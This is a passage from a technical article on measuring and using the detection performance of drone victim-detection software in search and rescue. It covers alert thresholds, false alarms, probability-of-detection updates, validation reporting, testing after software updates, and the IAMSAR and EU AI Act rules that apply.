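But false alarm rates often rise at new places. Venkat and Anjali measured rates 1.7 to 3.4 times as high. With that increase, B's 40 alarms would become 68 to 136, and the search would take two to three hours per km² instead of 96 minutes, while the time for A would rise by less than five minutes. Lowering the threshold also raised recall less in their tests than in the worked example. Recall rose only from 45% to 53% when false alarms nearly doubled, from 0.87 to 1.68 per picture.

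Venkat and Anjali plan to test whether pictures of ground known to be empty can be used to set the alert threshold for a new site. A team could take these pictures before a search by flying over a field it has already walked. This would control the number of false alarms, but the miss rate would still be unknown.

Some systems have two thresholds. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a system in which the drone stops for any detection above the higher threshold and waits for the operator. If a detection passes only the lower threshold, the drone looks more closely at the spot and sends the operator an alert that expires. If the closer look doesn't raise the score enough, the drone drops the detection and moves on. This saves time, but each dropped detection may be a miss, so the system should log where it was.

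**Sending a ground team** to every alarm favours the higher threshold. If each visit takes 20 minutes, A requires 40 minutes of walking per km² and B more than 13 hours. In 13 hours, three rescuers walking at 2 km/h, each with a sweep width of 40 m, could search the whole square kilometre at a coverage of 3.2. The random search formula gives a POD of 96% for that search, so the team would be better used searching on foot without the drone than following up B's alarms.

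*Optimal semi-adaptive search with false targets* (McCray, 2017) makes the same point about underwater recovery and mine clearance, where checking a contact is expensive. Before a ground team goes out, the drone team should look at the picture again and fly lower for a second view. If this leaves 3 of B's 40 alarms in doubt, the ground team needs an hour to check them.

Most false alarms on land are rocks, stumps and litter, which stay where they are. *Some Search Problems with False Contacts* shows that when searchers investigate such objects, the best plan depends on how many they have already found. If the team maps each object it has checked, later flights over the same ground will take less effort. But the team should still consider new alerts at a checked spot, because a person may have moved there since.

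### What a measured POD allows a search manager to do

Suppose a trial found 24 of 30 motionless volunteers, which gives a POD of 0.80 with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.92. A manager has two segments of 1 km² each, with POAs of 0.50 and 0.30, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over 4 km² of surrounding ground.

The manager can first use the measured POD to decide where to send the drone. Searching the first segment has a 40% chance of success and searching the second has 24%, so the drone starts with the first. If another crew had a POD of 0.9 there but needed four times as long, the manager could compare the two by their chance of success per hour.

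Suppose the drone searches both segments once and finds nobody. The manager now lowers the POAs, and the result depends on whether the calculation uses the average or the lower end of the interval:

| | With POD 0.80 | With POD 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| First segment | 28% | 38% |
| Second segment | 17% | 23% |
| Surrounding ground | 56% | 39% |
| Cumulative probability of success | 64% | 49% |

Whether to search a segment again can depend on which POD estimate is used. Suppose a second flight would find 30% of the people whom the first one missed. With the average POD, a second flight over the first segment adds 3 percentage points to the cumulative probability of success and a flight over 1 km² of new ground adds 4, so the drone should search the new ground. With the lower bound on POD, the second flight adds 6 points and the new ground adds 3, so the drone should search the first segment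 again.

However thoroughly a segment has been searched, some probability remains that a victim is there. A manager can leave it when another hour spent elsewhere would add more to the chance of finding a victim.

Deciding when to suspend the search is harder, because there is no set cumulative probability of success at which to stop. The 1979 international convention on maritime search and rescue requires operations to continue, where practicable, until all reasonable hope of rescuing survivors has passed, and it does not specify a probability of detection. The manager has to consider how long the person could survive, the danger to the searchers, and what further searching could achieve.

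A measured POD helps with the last of these. If every available method would add less than a point per day, more days of searching will probably not find the person. If a dog team could still add 10 points under the trees, the manager has a reason to continue. If the cumulative figure is 95% based on sound PODs, the manager should question the boundary of the search area before suspending the search.

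The manager can also tell the family which possibilities the search has not ruled out, for example that about a third of the remaining probability lies in the first segment. The team should keep the POA map and the pictures, because a new clue or a better detector may justify reexamining them.

### Why the lower bound is safer than the average

For one search of ground exactly like the trial's, the average POD is the correct value to use in the POA update. Using the lower bound instead adds a margin for real searches, where victims are usually better hidden than the trial's volunteers and crews are more tired.

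A manager who always uses the lower bound will keep the drone over the wrong ground for longer if the person walked out of the area on the first day. It is therefore worth doing the calculation with both figures. If they lead to the same decision, the uncertainty doesn't matter. If they lead to different decisions, as in the example, the best next step may be to search the disputed segment with a different method, such as dogs, which would add information whichever figure is right.

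The lower bound on detection probability has to come from tests in conditions like those of the search, even if those tests included only a few volunteers. A lower bound of 0.90 from 200 volunteers on open moorland does not apply to a spruce plantation.

### When no trial matches the conditions

A manager often has no trial for the terrain, season or type of victim at hand. The safest course is then to leave the segment's POA unchanged if the flight finds no one, so that the segment remains open for a method with a known POD.

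If a trial's conditions were clearly harder in every respect, its lower bound is a cautious substitute. It is not always obvious which conditions are harder, though, since a detector that works from 100 m may fail from 10 m.

A quick local test can also reveal a very poor detector. Five rescuers in dull clothes lie down in similar cover, away from the search, and the drone passes over them once. If the software misses all five, its POD there is almost certainly below 45%, and the manager should not rely on it. If it finds all five, the POD could still be as low as 55%, so passing the test is only weak evidence that the detector is good.

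Weather can change during a flight so that conditions no longer match those of the trial. IMO's *IAMSAR Manual Volume II* (2019), the international handbook for coordinating searches, warns that a cloud ceiling of 150 m normally reduces the sweep width, and that rain or snow may stop an aircraft from finishing its area. The manager should calculate the POD from the lines the drone actually flew and the conditions it met.

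### What a validation report should state

A manager can match a trial to a search only if the trial's report describes both the system and the conditions. An invented example shows the minimum:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Software | Version 4.2, unchanged throughout the trial |
| Alert threshold | 0.35, chosen before the trial |
| Camera and flight | 20-megapixel colour camera pointing straight down, 55 m above the ground, 5 m/s, lines 60 m apart |
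| Terrain | Birch and heather in two valleys, neither in the detector's training pictures |
| Weather | 4 to 9 °C, overcast, wind up to 6 m/s |
| Targets | 30 motionless volunteers in dull clothes, 15 lying and 15 sitting, at random positions |
| Detection | 24 of 30 found, POD 0.80, 95% interval 0.61 to 0.92, for the software and reviewer together |
| False alarms | 31 over 1 km² of empty ground, 95% interval 21 to 44 |
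| Not tested | Darkness, snow, closed conifer canopy, warm ground, moving people |

A POD is valid only for the track spacing that produced it. From 55 m, this camera photographs a strip about 82 m wide. A team that spaced its lines 120 m apart would leave almost a third of the ground unphotographed, and the POD of 0.80 would no longer apply. If a report also gives the sweep width, managers can work out the POD for other spacings.

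The last row is the easiest to leave out, but a manager may need it most. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the system works in snow or was never tested there.

SAVIOUR, the Norwegian trial, is a good model for recording conditions. Nilsen and colleagues list each day's cloud, rain, temperature and estimated wind, and how the weather affected the crews. They also give each camera's thermal resolution and lens, and the size of each operator's screen, which ranged from 7 to 32 inches. They say much less about the one team with detection software. They explain that the developers had trained the model on similar terrain but give no version or threshold, so another team could not repeat that set-up.

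### When an update or a new camera calls for a new trial

An update can raise recall, the figure developers usually announce, and still miss people the old version found. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these misses negative flips and measures them as the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that they can occur even when developers train both versions on the same data and change only the network's design.

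Suppose the old version finds 48 of 60 volunteers and the new one finds 51. The new version found 8 people whom the old one missed and missed 5 whom the old one found, a negative flip rate of 5 out of 60, or 8%. The net gain of three people is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would occur more than half the time.

The same comparison is useful during a search. The new version found 8 of the 12 people the old one missed. Running it on stored pictures of a segment the old version has already covered is therefore a second search, with a POD of 67% for anyone who is visible in the pictures but was missed the first time. Together the two versions found 56 of the 60 people, so a team with time to check both sets of alarms might reasonably run both.

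Retraining a detector can unintentionally change its results. Venkat and Anjali trained a standard detector twice by the same recipe, on different machines and software versions. At thresholds meant to allow 0.5 false alarms per picture, one run had 45% recall with 0.87 false alarms per picture, and the other had 53% recall with 1.70. Kim and colleagues adapted the detector OWLv2 to forest pictures three times, changing only the random starting point. The standard deviation of its average precision for people was 3.2 points between runs, larger than the average gain of one point from the adaptation.

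The kind of change determines the kind of test:

| What changed | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The network, the threshold or the typed search words | Run the new set-up on the trial's stored pictures and count gains and losses person by person |
| The camera, lens, flying height or image compression | Fly over volunteers again, because the stored pictures no longer resemble the new ones |
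| The way alerts appear to the reviewer | Test reviewers on stored pictures with people in them |
| The season, terrain or kind of missing person | Run a new trial, or treat the flight as unmatched |

Stored pictures make it easy to test every update, but they stop being a useful test if the supplier trains the software on them. The team should keep them from the supplier and add new flights from time to time so that nobody tunes the software to the same 60 volunteers. Until the team has tested an update, it can keep using the old version, whose weaknesses it knows.

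### What the rules require

The International Maritime Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization revise their *International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue Manual* (IAMSAR) every three years. The current edition of *IAMSAR Manual, Volume II*, which is for search coordinators, came out in December 2025. According to *Your Feedback Needed on Use of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in SAR Operations*, a request from the International Maritime Rescue Federation to its members, the manual mentions remotely piloted aircraft only briefly. The United States has proposed adding general material on them, with more detail to follow, and the two organisations plan amendments for the 2028 edition. For now, a coast guard that wants to validate detection software has to set its own standard.

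**United States.** In 2003, Cooper and colleagues recommended a standard method for planning land searches and better procedures for estimating POD. The national *Land Search and Rescue Addendum* was published in November 2011. The earliest use of detection software that Murphy and Manzini found in a search came four years later. States and counties run most land searches, so a team also has to check its own agency's rules.

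The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with the standards body ASTM International to develop test lanes for small drones. Pilots fly set patterns and read small targets inside buckets. This tests the pilot's control and the camera's sharpness, which a detection trial also needs. It does not measure the chance of finding a person whose position the crew doesn't know. A test method binds an agency only if the agency or its regulator adopts it.

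**European Union.** The AI Act (European Union, 2024) puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (19 May 2026) explain that emergency services may include search and rescue organisations.

One of their examples, a system that uses data from drones and other sources to show a commander where casualties are, is very close to victim detection. It falls within the category but is exempt because it only organizes existing facts and does not set priorities. Software that marks possible people on a map for a reviewer to check would probably be exempt too. A system that recommended where to send rescuers, or triggered their dispatch, would be high-risk even if a person made the final decision.

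The exemption fits alerts better than segments marked as clear. A reviewer can check an alert, but a map that marks a segment as clear relies on an estimate of the software's miss rate. If a program lowers the POA by itself and proposes the next segment, it helps decide where rescuers go, and the draft's reasoning suggests that it would count as high-risk. The guidelines do not cover this case.

The Act has a separate entry for systems that detect people in border control, and a coast guard's detector could fall under it if it serves both border surveillance and rescue.

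The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the EU AI Act, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for this group of systems. Systems already in service by then are generally outside the duties until their design changes significantly, so a major update could bring old software under the Act. Existing systems intended for public authorities, which would include police and fire services, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

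Even then, the Act will require developers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy and how they measured it, but it won't require a field trial or set a minimum POD. A developer could comply by reporting recall on a set of test pictures. A rescue service that wants the POD for its own terrain will have to ask for it in the purchase contract or measure it itself.
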